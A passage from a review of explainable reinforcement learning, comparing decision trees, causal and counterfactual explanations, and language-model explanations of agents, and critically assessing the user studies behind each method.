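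Making a tree smaller can also make each question harder. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents trees whose questions combine several features, and claims that people can explain and edit them. A question such as "Is the gap minus twice the speed less than 5?" may replace several simpler ones, but it takes more work to answer and is harder to picture. Programs raise the same issue. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a car-racing game to follow short programs, which the paper describes as easier to interpret than neural networks. Programmers would surely find them easier, but the participants who struggled with if-else code might not.

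Removing or grouping irrelevant details can also shorten rules. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) studied both techniques in experiments with people in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. In the invented policy, the word "clear" groups two details, that a lane exists and that no vehicles are nearby.

### When people can read the rules but not understand the agent

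A tree also needs features that readers can understand. *ReShap*'s tree for Ms. Pacman uses 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen. It first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but no one knows what feature 13 represents. When a language model puts the tree into sentences, the explanation is still that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold. For the spacecraft game, the same method produces a tree based on falling speed and rotation, so a reader can see that the agent fires the main engine when it is falling too fast. Both printed trees are cut to three levels for readability, but the reported scores come from the full trees, so a reader sees only an approximation of the policy that the researchers tested.

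In the study with people, 50 participants each answered four questions about which action the Ms. Pacman tree would select, then rated how much they trusted it. The study tested no other format and had no group without the tree, so it can't show that the tree helped. The published questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but none for feature 13, which the tree tests first. The features may have been renumbered, but readers can't check the answers from the questions as published.

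Meaningful features don't fully solve the problem, because a policy's overall behaviour emerges over many steps. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, studied agents with some memory of their past. The researchers used one tree to choose actions and another to determine when to switch to a different set of rules. They could easily turn these trees into English sentences that described the rules completely, but they judged that the sentences still didn't give a person an intuitive explanation. In one case, the sentences described an agent that first moves south, then at some point turns east, then north, then west, and a person had to work out that it was going in circles.

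The invented highway policy has a similar hidden pattern. The car moves left whenever it catches up with a vehicle and has room, and no rule makes it return to the right afterwards. In steady traffic, it will drift out of the right-hand lane and then mostly alternate between the other two. This pattern follows from the tree's three short questions, but a passenger could answer them all correctly without noticing it. Siu and colleagues suggest showing rules together with examples of the behaviour they produce. A minute of video beside the tree would make the drift obvious, and the tree would show which rule causes it.

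## Answers to "why" and "why not" questions

The invented tree for the highway car shows which rule makes the car move left. It doesn't show what is wrong with staying behind the truck, which is probably what a passenger who asks "Why did it do that?" wants to know. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who reviewed social science research on explanation, concluded that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Researchers in this field call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". People often leave the foil unsaid, so "Why did you move left?" could mean "instead of staying in your lane?" or "instead of slowing down?", and the two questions need different answers.

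Miller also found that people want a few selected causes instead of a complete list. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) add that the right selection depends on what the listener already knows. A passenger watching the truck needs to hear only that the next lane is faster, while one reading a book also needs to hear about the truck.

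Explanations of this type come in three kinds, shown here for the same lane change:

| Kind | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | What led to the action, or what the action brings about | "The truck ahead is slow, and moving left lets the car speed up." |
| Contrastive | How the action compares with one alternative | "Moving left gets the car to 30 metres per second by the third second. Staying keeps it at 22." |
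| Counterfactual | A change in the situation that would have changed the action | "If the truck had been going at 30 metres per second, the car would have stayed in its lane." |

The contrastive example changes the action and keeps the situation the same, while the counterfactual example changes the situation and lets the agent choose again. Researchers don't use these terms consistently, and some call both examples counterfactual. The counterfactual tests described earlier ask people to find the kind of change shown in the last row themselves.

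### Comparing the consequences of two choices

One way to answer a "why not" question is to simulate both choices and report the difference. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, designed such a method and illustrated it with an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of right and then up. The method has four steps:

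1. Turn the user's suggestion into a policy, by adding a bonus to the Q-values of the suggested actions.
2. Simulate the agent's own policy and the suggested one for the same number of steps.
3. Translate the states and outcomes into words such as "next to the monster" or "in a trap", using classifiers trained for the purpose.
4. Remove the consequences that both policies share, and put the rest into a sentence.

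The bonus in the first step shrinks with distance from the present state. If d is the distance and σ sets how far the suggestion reaches, the bonus is multiplied by

w = e^(−(d/σ)²)

At a distance of σ, 37% of the bonus remains, and at 2σ less than 2%. The simulated agent therefore follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its original behaviour. This is fairer to the suggestion than forcing the agent to repeat one action long after that action has stopped making sense.

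The second and fourth steps can both leave out information. The simplest version of the method simulates only the most likely course of events. If moving left carries a 20% chance of hitting a van, as in the example with reward bars, the most likely run has no crash, so the passenger would hear about the extra speed but not the risk. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the method could cover many possible runs instead. They also describe a one-sided comparison, which lists only the outcomes that the agent's choice produces and the alternative doesn't, so it would not mention that the car gives up the right-hand lane.

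Their experiment measured preferences, not understanding. They showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations for the grid, asked which one helped more, and then asked which properties had guided the choice. Participants favoured explanations that covered the agent's strategy over ones about a single action, and they favoured ones with ample information. The second preference seems to conflict with Miller's finding about a few selected causes, but people comparing two texts at leisure may want more information than they can use in practice. The researchers acknowledge that the best single action in this grid was usually obvious, so explaining it may have seemed pointless. Some of the explanations were contrastive and others listed every consequence, but the researchers did not ask participants whether contrast had guided their choices.

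### Tracing a causal graph from an action to its goal

Madumal and colleagues explain an action by what it leads to. Their agent plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. A graph links the variables, and each arrow belongs to an action:

build supply depot → more supply depots → (train marines) → more units → (attack) → enemy units and buildings destroyed

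A designer draws the graph by hand, which Saulières calls the method's shortcoming. While the agent trains, a program uses the agent's recorded experience to estimate the size of each effect, such as how many units the agent gains by training marines when it has a given number of depots and barracks.

To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It keeps only the action's first effect, the last link before the rewards, and the rewards. To answer a "why not" question, it also follows the chain for the alternative action and keeps only the variables whose values differ between the two. For example, if a user asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the program answers that building a supply depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots, and that the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings.

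In the experiment, 120 people recruited online watched five short clips of the agent. Ninety of them asked "why" or "why not" about any action. Of these, 30 saw causal explanations, 30 saw a more detailed causal version, and 30 saw an older type that listed the variables an action was likely to increase. The other 30 people only watched the clips. Everyone then saw eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A right answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a person who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16.

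| | Average score out of 16 | Right answers out of 8 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.53 | 4.2 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.5 |

Participants who saw causal explanations scored higher than those who saw no explanation (p = .006) or the list of variables (p = .034). This is good evidence by the standards of the field, because the test used clips that the explanations hadn't covered, and half of them required participants to combine chains from different clips. The relevant-variable group also saw text with a graph, so the causal group's lead over it probably came from content rather than format. The detailed version did no better than the shorter one, which fits Miller's account, although the study was too small to show that the extra detail did harm. Participants who asked more questions didn't score higher,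 and trust in the agent didn't differ significantly between the groups.

### Adding the action that comes next

A causal chain can leave out what the agent plans to do later. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same team first asked 30 people to explain the StarCraft agent in their own words and collected 240 explanations. Many referred to something the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers". Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C.

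Explanations from the team's new method include B, the distal action, which is the action that the current one makes possible. A small decision tree copies the agent's policy and supplies the reasons for the current action, while the causal graph filters out any reason that has no causal link to that action. A second neural network, trained on sequences of the agent's moves, predicts the distal action. An explanation might be that the agent trains a marine because it has fewer units than the ideal 18, and to enable an attack.

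Ninety people tried three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation or none, and answered four questions per scenario. In the first two they predicted the agent's next action. In the third they worked with the agent on a building task and chose their own next action.

| | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a lost unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
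| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios, but they clearly beat causal ones only in the building task. That makes sense, because a partner who knows what the agent is preparing to do can work out how to help. The study also retested the original causal explanations, which did less well than before. They beat no explanation by 4 to 15 points, and the difference was significant only in the fighting scenario, on one of two tests. (The article gives two figures for causal explanations in the first scenario.) With 30 people for each combination, the study could have missed real benefits of that size.

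### What pulls an agent towards a path or away from it

The Q-values that guide an agent combine all its good and bad experiences into one number. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, recover some of what this loses by training extra networks beside the agent, one for each source of reward. These "influence predictors" learn from the same experiences as the agent but receive only their own source's reward, with any minus sign removed:

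U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ maxₐ′ U_c(s′, a′)

Here r_c is the reward from source c and s′ is the next state. When a user asks why the agent didn't go another way, the program simulates both paths, averages each source's influence along them and describes the difference in words, explaining that going down passes near the dangerous blue obstacles, so going up is safer. Reward bars give similar information but require an agent built to keep its rewards separate, while influence predictors don't require changes to the agent.

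Because the formula takes a maximum, U_c is high wherever the agent *could* soon reach source c by heading straight for it. For a crash, influence therefore measures how close the agent is to danger rather than its risk of crashing. If the highway car is driving alongside a van and γ is 0.9, the crash source has an influence of 0.9 on the choice to continue straight, even though the car's policy would never steer into the van.

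The experiment used a small grid in which the agent had to reach a green square by going up or down, past coloured shapes. One colour was dangerous, and participants weren't told which. In the first round, the researchers chose the dangerous colour after each person had predicted a direction, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. All 81 participants then saw the right answer, and three of the four groups also got an explanation. Two more rounds followed with the same dangerous colour.

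| | Both later predictions right |
|---|---|
| Influence explanation | 86% (18 of 21) |
| Average Q-value of each path | 67% (14 of 21) |
| Heat map of expected reward | 63% (12 of 19) |
| No explanation | 55% (11 of 20) |

The heat map showed how much reward the agent expected from each square, so it wasn't a saliency map. Someone guessing would get both rounds right a quarter of the time. Only the difference between influence explanations and no explanation was significant, and influence explanations led Q-values by just four people.

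Participants who saw the influence explanation also learned which colour was dangerous, the one fact they needed. Those who saw the Q-value explanation got two numbers, such as 9.85 for up and 9.69 for down, and had to work out the cause themselves. A note reading "Blue is dangerous" might have worked as well as the full sentence. Testing a group that saw only the note would have shown whether the comparison between paths adds anything. Alabdulkarim and colleagues also applied the method to a game modelled on Minecraft, with 15 influence predictors, but they report only computer checks for that game.

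### Pictures of a situation that would change the action

For an agent that plays a game using images of the screen, a counterfactual explanation can also be an image. If Pacman doesn't take the shortest route to a pill, he may be avoiding a ghost, or the agent may not have recognised the route. A second image in which the ghost is gone and Pacman takes the shortest route suggests that he was avoiding the ghost.

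Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, generate such images with a technique that converts pictures between several categories, in this case the agent's actions. They sort thousands of screens by the action the agent chooses in each, then train a network to turn, for example, an "up" screen into a "right" screen. Training rewards the network for images that look like the real game and match the new action. The network must also be able to turn the altered image back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

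In a test of the new counterfactual images, people recruited online studied three Pacman agents with different rewards. They saw five important moments for each agent and picked the objects that mattered most to its strategy, and they could earn one point per agent. People who saw no counterfactual images averaged 0.8 points out of 3, those who saw images from an older method averaged 1.18, and those who saw the new images averaged 1.65. Scores with the new images were significantly higher than with no images (p = .001) and with the older images (p = .038).

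The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers recruited 30 people per group but excluded seven from the group with the new images, two from the group with the older ones and none from the group without images. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the images, which couldn't apply to the group without them. The groups with images may therefore have kept more attentive people.

The images also did not help people choose which agent should play for them, whether the goal was to score points or to survive. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice requires knowledge of the game as well as the agent. In Pacman, an aggressive agent can earn more points by eating ghosts, but many people assume that an agent that survives longer will score more.

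A picture can also show a situation that could never arise. *RACCER* (2023) instead looks for counterfactual situations that the agent could reach from its current one and that reliably lead to the other action. In its user study, people who saw *RACCER*'s counterfactuals predicted agents' behaviour more accurately than people who saw images made by Huber and colleagues' method, who were correct 71% of the time.

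### Interactive questions and chances of success

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, an interactive display in which the user picks a situation and asks why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another, or when it takes an action in general. The answers come from a decision tree that copies the policy, and the display highlights the features that led to the choice. For an agent that recommends HIV drugs, these include the number of infected cells.

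People without training in reinforcement learning tried PolicyExplainer with the drug agent, a taxi and a box-stacking robot. Mishra and colleagues conclude that it improved understanding and trust more than written explanations did. But the written explanations came from a different method, so the result doesn't show that a display is better than text. In all these systems, people choose from a fixed set of questions, whereas they can ask a language model any question.

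Robots can also explain an action by its chance of success. Saulières describes a version in which the agent learns a table of these probabilities alongside its Q-values. In Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, non-experts rated such explanations above technical ones based on Q-values, and also preferred explanations that included a counterfactual. "Turning left gives me an 80% chance of reaching the table" is easier to follow than "Turning left has a Q-value of 1.8". But these are only ratings, and people may prefer the probability even when the agent bases its choice on something else. With a van in the middle lane, the highway car has an 80% chance of avoiding a crash if it moves left and a 100% chance if it stays. It moves left anyway because the expected reward is higher, so an explanation by chance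 of success would make the choice look like a mistake.

### A causal graph tested on experienced players

*CausalXRL*, published in 2026, removes the need to draw the causal graph by hand. Experts still choose the variables, but an algorithm infers the arrows between them from recorded games. In the paper's strategy game, the variables are the numbers of each type of unit. One graph showed that more blue barracks led to more blue ranged units, which led to fewer red heavy units. A viewer could take this as the blue agent's plan.

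Eight people tested the graphs. Each had played strategy games for over seven years, and they averaged more than 1,000 hours of play. The article includes no information about whether they had AI training, so they may or may not count as non-experts in this report's sense, but they were not typical passengers or patients. They answered eight of eight questions about what would happen next with a graph and four of eight without one. Without graphs, they could look back at earlier moments and see how much each feature had contributed to the agent's choice.

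That is encouraging for a trial of this size, which *CausalXRL* presents as exploratory. One participant thought beginners would catch on quickly, but another thought two arrows contradicted each other. The arrows showed that making more of one unit meant making fewer of another, and the experimenter had to explain the trade-off. This participant had seven years' experience, so a novice would probably need the same help.

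### A good reason that isn't the agent's reason

All these methods can produce a convincing reason that played no part in the agent's choice. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* identifies this problem in the same team's earlier StarCraft method. The equations in that method's causal graph describe the game and not the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. An agent that built a supply depot at the same point in every game, whatever the situation, would get the same sensible explanation as one that built it because it needed one. The distal version reduces the problem by taking its reasons from a copy of the policy, but a copy can choose the same action for a different reason. *CausalXRL* also warns that its graphs don't recover the agent's internal reasoning.

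The risk is greatest when people supply the reasons. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe an older technique, rationale generation, in which a model learns from people's accounts of what they would do in the agent's place. Its explanations sound natural, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the agent made its decisions.

Researchers usually check how closely an explanation method matches the agent's behaviour. The influence predictors together agreed with the grid agent 72% of the time, and 83% in states where at least one influence was strong. The decision tree for the StarCraft agent reached 97%. These checks can expose a poor match, but a high score doesn't prove that the reasons given are right. For example, a passenger might be told that the highway car moved left because the truck ahead was slow, when in fact it moves left whenever any vehicle is within 30 metres.

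| Test situation | Prediction based on the explanation | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Slow truck 20 m ahead | Moves left | Moves left |
| Slow van 25 m ahead | Moves left | Moves left |
| Fast truck 20 m ahead | Stays in its lane | Moves left |

Someone who believed the false reason would get full marks on a test that used only slow vehicles, because the true and false reasons lead to different predictions only for the fast truck. To detect false reasons, a study therefore has to change the stated cause, run the agent again and include the changed situations in the test.

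Researchers can also build agents whose reasons they already know. Huber and colleagues describe an experiment by Olson and co-workers with two agents that played Space Invaders, one of which couldn't see the player's own laser cannon. Accurate counterfactual images for that agent should leave the cannon where it is, since moving it can't affect the agent's choice. The images did this, and participants could identify the flawed agent, which they couldn't have done if the explanations had been the same for both agents.

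A study could also give one group false but plausible reasons. If that group rates its explanations as highly as the other groups do, the ratings reflect how convincing a reason sounds. If it also predicts the agent's behaviour as well, the test doesn't distinguish true reasons from false ones. The grid experiment would probably have passed this check, because someone who believed that the wrong colour was dangerous would have expected the agent to go the wrong way. The Pacman experiment is less likely to have passed. When the researchers ran the three agents on altered images, the agents took the action the image was supposed to produce only 46% to 59% of the time with the new method, and 20% to 28% with the older one. Yet people who saw either kind of image scored higher on average than people who saw none. They may have learned which objects mattered from images that were wrong about what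 the agent would do. Researchers could remove the false images with little extra work by running the agent on each image first and showing only the ones that work.

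## Language models as explainers and as the agents explained

A language model, a neural network trained to produce text, can explain an agent in its own words instead of filling in fixed sentences, but it can also give a fluent reason that nothing in the agent's policy supports. Researchers have used language models to describe other agents since at least 2023, and the agent being explained is now often a language model too.

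### From a policy to a paragraph

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, explained two agents that cooperate in a simulated rescue mission. The mission takes place in a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents have to explore the rooms to find either. The method has four steps:

1. Train a decision tree to copy the agent's policy.
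2. For the decision in question, follow the tree from top to bottom and keep each question and its answer. This is the decision path.
3. Put the path into a prompt, along with a description of the mission, a note on what a decision path is, and a few worked examples.
4. Have a language model write the explanation.

False statements can enter an explanation at several points. In the invented policy for the highway car, the path for a lane change is "A vehicle is less than 30 m ahead. The left lane is clear. The car moves left." A language model might turn this into "The car moves left to overtake a slow truck and will then return to the right-hand lane." A good driver would do that, but the policy doesn't check the speed of the vehicle ahead and has no rule for returning to the right. The path itself can also be wrong, since the tree is only a copy.

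To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues used agents with known strategies. Some cleared rubble or treated victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. The language model received the decision path, a sample of the agent's past states and actions, or only the current situation. The researchers then marked its explanations by hand. The hardest cases were moves that fitted both strategies:

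| Information in the prompt | Named the strategy correctly: agents that act at once | Named the strategy correctly: agents that explore first |
|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% |
| Sample of states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| Current situation only | 70% | 0% |

Each figure covers only 20 explanations, but the pattern is clear. Without the path, the language model assumed the agents would act at once, as most people would expect of a rescuer, so its explanations were right when the agent happened to do so.

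The path also reduced false statements. They appeared in 0% to 15% of explanations that used it, depending on the strategy and the type of situation, and in 12% to 60% of those based on the current situation alone. But a path gives little information about where an agent is going. For exploring agents with a distant destination, the explanations identified the right strategy 90% of the time but the right destination only 25%.

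A third kind of agent followed a set route and ignored both rubble and victims. Given a sample of this agent's behaviour, the language model correctly predicted 65% of the agent's next moves but never gave the right reason for them. The sample showed that the agent mostly went north and south, which was enough to predict those moves.

### Preferences that ignored false statements

Zhang and colleagues then showed 40 people pairs of explanations for the same decision, along with what the agent did next, and asked which was more helpful. Over 1,106 comparisons, people preferred the explanations based on decision paths to those based on sampled behaviour and to a template that listed the conditions on the path. They did not prefer explanations by a human expert who knew the agents' strategies.

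The comparison with the template nearly tests wording alone, since both texts were based on the same path. But the language model could add an inference, such as that the agent was only interested in exploring, which readers of the template had to make for themselves.

About half of the explanations based on sampled behaviour contained a false statement, and participants liked those about as much as the accurate ones. Either they didn't notice the errors or the errors didn't bother them. They didn't have to predict anything, so the study can't show whether the explanations they preferred helped them understand the agents.

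In a smaller study, ten people could also question the language model for five minutes. They found this helpful when the agent unexpectedly explored first, but not when it acted immediately. Some asked what the agent would do in a different situation. The language model had to infer the answer because the method doesn't run the policy on the changed situation. A safer version would run the policy first and have the language model report the result.

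### Checking the text against the agent's actions

In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use the language model only to translate the user's question into a database query. For the question "When will you slow down?", the query collects every recorded state in which the agent slowed down. A program then converts the numbers in those states into levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar states and finds the conditions that each group shares. A template puts the conditions into words. The researchers tried three language models for this last step, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

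The method then turns the text back into rules and compares them with what the agent did. Suppose the highway car's explanations include "moves left when a vehicle is close ahead", and the records contain 100 states with a vehicle close ahead. The car moved left in 70 of them, moved right in 20 and slowed down in 10. One way to weight a rule is

weight = (states that meet the condition and led to the action) ÷ (states that meet the condition)

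Moving left has the highest weight, 0.7, so the rules predict it every time and are right in 70 of the 100 states. The same condition also appears in the explanations for moving right and slowing down. Terra and colleagues count such duplicates because repeated conditions make an explanation ambiguous. Here the duplicates show that the text omits whether the lanes are clear. The researchers also count the states that no condition covers, and they let the rules control the agent to see how well it performs.

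These checks need no participants and can expose a sentence that sounds clear but doesn't specify what the agent will do. They only work on text made of conditions and actions. For example, "The car is trying to save time" can't be turned into a rule without further interpretation. As in tests with people, the checks can reveal a false reason only if the records include situations where it leads to a wrong prediction.

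### A dialogue about a family's afternoon

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (March 2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, tested whether a dialogue with a language model helps people more than template answers do. They used a planner, a program that works out a whole schedule in advance, instead of an agent with a learned policy. Participants had to plan an afternoon for a parent and two children, and there wasn't time for everything.

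In a simple version, the parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match overlap. An algorithm finds two things:

- A **conflict** is a set of activities that can't all fit, although they would if any one of them were dropped. Here it is dinner and the match.
- A **correction** is a set of activities whose removal makes the rest fit, with nothing removed unnecessarily. Here it is either dinner or the match.

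The real task had 19 activities worth one to three points each, with 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Participants had 15 minutes to find the feasible selection with the most points, and could try as many selections as they liked. The best feasible selection scored 27 points. It left out the parent's drink with friends, which was worth three points, so people couldn't find it by keeping the most valuable activities. Neither the planner nor the language model was given the points, so the explanations couldn't reveal the best selection.

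The study included 131 people recruited online, who could earn a bonus of up to £5 for a good plan. One group of 65 picked questions from a fixed list and received template answers. The other 66 could type any question, and a language model translated it for the algorithm and put the result into words. The model also suggested up to three questions at a time, a feature the researchers had added after people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions. In the main study, 62% of the second group's questions came from these suggestions.

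| | Template answers (65 people) | Language-model dialogue (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of best plan, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Found the best possible plan | 9 people (14%) | 10 people (15%) |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores was not significant. The published spread of scores implies a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the dialogue could have helped or harmed slightly, but a large effect is unlikely.

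People in the dialogue group asked half as many questions, but each one could cover more. A question such as "Can I add anything else?" made the program check every remaining activity, so an average of 11 questions produced 42 queries to the algorithm. The groups' plans were about equally good, but people in the dialogue group gave significantly higher ratings to the help they received, both for improving their plans and for making the task easier.

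Dialogue users tended to score higher than template users after the same number of attempts, but the difference wasn't significant, and the two groups did about equally well after the same amount of time. Fouilhé and colleagues nevertheless describe "better performance" with the dialogue. In the dialogue group, people who asked more questions reached higher scores (r = 0.33, p = .007), while the template group showed no such pattern. Perhaps using the dialogue more helped people plan better. More motivated people may also have both asked more and planned better, although it's then unclear why this didn't happen with templates.

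The two interfaces differed in layout and suggestions as well as wording, so even a clear difference in scores would have been hard to attribute to the language model. The researchers checked 100 of the model's translations of people's questions and found 91 correct, but did not measure the accuracy of its answers. Despite the emphasis on conversation, half of the conversations consisted of one question and one answer.

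The three systems divide the work differently:

| | Interprets the question | Works out the answer | Writes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Language model | Decision tree and language model | Language model |
| Terra and colleagues | Language model | Program that summarises records | Template |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Language model | Planning algorithm | Language model |

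The middle column probably matters most. An algorithm that calculates which activities clash gives the language model a definite result to report, whereas a model that has to infer an agent's intentions can guess based on what a sensible agent would do. The language model can still introduce errors when it rewords a correct result.

### What a user of a language-model agent can see

Many newer agents consist of a language model with access to tools. The model reads a request, runs a web search or a program, reads the result and chooses the next step. Such an agent has a policy in the same sense as the highway car, but its states and many of its actions are text. If someone asks it to book a flight, there are four main things they could be shown:

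| Format | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A plan before the agent acts | "I'll compare fares, then book the cheapest direct flight" | The agent may depart from it |
| A record of its steps | Every search, web page and payment | It can be far too long to read |
| A summary of the record | "Booked the 9:40 on Friday after three searches" | It may omit or invent steps |
| The agent's stated reasoning | "I chose this flight because it is direct" | It may not be the real reason |

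Only the plan lets the user object before the agent has spent any money, provided the agent waits for approval. But a plan can't include problems the agent hasn't met yet, such as a sold-out flight. The record includes those, and it is the best evidence of what the agent did. In one recent set of records, from agents that answered research questions, the longest had around 250,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Few travellers would read that much to check one booking, so in practice travellers depend on a summary.

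### Turning a record into an explanation

A language model can summarise a record directly, but Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, found that such summaries were often unfaithful. Their framework, published in September 2026, first converts the record (the "execution trace") into a structured report and then has a language model put the report into words. It works like this:

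1. A program converts the record into a standard list of steps.
2. A language model splits the user's request into separate requirements.
3. At each step, the language model notes whether the agent is treating each requirement as settled, judging by its next action, and whether the record contains evidence for it. Every such claim has to point to a place in the record.
4. A program rejects claims whose pointers don't lead to suitable evidence, then compares the agent's behaviour with the evidence that remains.
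5. The language model writes an explanation from this report, without adding anything to it.

Suppose a user asks for a direct flight to Rome on Friday for under £200, and wants to know the luggage allowance. The agent finds a flight and next searches for a cheaper ticket on it. The report might contain:

| Requirement | Does the agent treat it as settled? | Evidence in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
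| On Friday | Yes | The search result gives the date | Externally grounded |
| Direct | Yes | None | Ungrounded |
| Under £200 | No | The search result gives a price of £180 | Missed external evidence |
| Luggage allowance | No | None | Genuine gap |

The second row is the most useful to the traveller because it shows that the agent assumed the flight was direct without checking. The third shows the agent doing unnecessary work. A fluent summary could easily leave out both.

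The framework also accepts the agent's own words as evidence, which is a weakness. If the agent had written "This flight is direct" in its notes without checking, the label would change from "ungrounded" to "self-grounded", which counts as agreement between behaviour and evidence. The separate label at least lets a careful reader see that the agent was the only source. The framework also doesn't assess whether the final answer is correct.

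Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on 548 records from three agents that answered questions using tools. A human annotator wrote reference reports for 32 of the records, and the framework's reports captured 82% of the entries in these references on average. A language model that filled in the same report in one go captured only 6%, though the marking was strict, with any error in an entry counting against it.

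Human raters gave 97% of the framework's written explanations a positive overall rating, compared with 31% of the summaries that a language model wrote directly from the record. They rated 73% of these direct summaries positively for completeness but judged 46% unfaithful to the record. A user who sees only the summary could easily also think it complete, and would have no way to discover the errors.

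The framework is meant for end users, but this evaluation did not test it on them. The raters judged the quality of the explanations and could check them against the annotated records. Nobody had to use an explanation to predict the agent's next step, or to notice that the agent had never checked whether the flight was direct. A test with lay people could plant such a mistake in a record and compare how many people find it when given the framework's explanation, a direct summary or the record alone.

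### Asking the model to explain itself

Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict what the model will answer next. The 28 volunteers were students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Most used language models often, but only two knew explainable AI in depth.

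Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second round, they repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer also shown. One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no and explained that Oscars have a different shape and weight and would get damaged. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to match the pins' size, shape and weight.

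| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose by more than a point, while accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 14 more right answers in 700. That small increase in accuracy could be due to chance, or to practice, because everyone did the round with explanations second and no group repeated the task without them.

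The participants' comments show that an explanation can help when it states a rule that also answers the follow-up question. One participant read GPT-4's statement that school lunch programmes serve *eligible* students and correctly worked out its view on whether all students are guaranteed lunch. An explanation can also mislead when it contains a plausible detail that has no bearing on the next answer. One person read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a right prediction to a wrong one.

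Explanations also helped little with follow-ups that changed a condition, like the one about the Oscars. People predicted 36% of these correctly without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. The explanations covered the original situation and often didn't mention the changed condition.

The experiment shows that a model's explanation can make people much more confident without making them much more accurate. However, it tested GPT-4, a model from 2023, on yes-or-no questions about facts rather than on tasks such as booking a flight. Newer models may explain themselves better or worse, and an agent's actions may be easier or harder to predict than a model's answers to factual questions.

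### Language models in place of participants

Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to two other language models, which seemed to benefit from the explanations far more than people did. Averaged over explanations from three models, the weaker predictor gained about 31 percentage points and the stronger one, GPT-4.1, about 15. A researcher who tested only the language models would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful.

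Part of the difference comes from the scoring. The language models could reply that they couldn't guess, which counted as wrong, whereas people had to choose yes or no. With GPT-4's explanations, GPT-4.1 answered about 82% of the questions instead of 65%, which raised its score even where its judgement was no better. For a fairer comparison, one can assume that a forced guess on the remaining questions would have been right half the time:

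| | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 63% | 2 points |
| GPT-4.1, refusals count as wrong | 55% | 72% | 17 points |
| GPT-4.1, refusals replaced by guesses | 72% | 81% | 9 points |

This halves the gain, but the remaining gain is still much larger than the gain for people. The language models also answered many more questions than people did, so the comparison isn't exact. On the questions that both answered, people and a language model made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

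Language models are also unreliable at rating explanations. In the study of execution traces, Vineis and colleagues compared a human's ratings with those of a language model. Of 23 summaries written directly from the record, the human rated 22% positively overall, while the language model rated 83% positively. Across all types of explanation, the human rated 33 negatively overall, and the language model rated only 11 of those negatively.

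The model did better when it could compare an explanation with the framework's structured report. With the report, it flagged 14 of the 16 explanations that the human had found unfaithful to the record, but also about 20 that the human had accepted. Language models could help screen out poor explanations before a study begins, with a person rechecking whatever the model flags. But this screening doesn't measure how well a traveller would understand an explanation, so whether an explanation helps people still has to be tested on people.

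## People's ratings compared with their test scores

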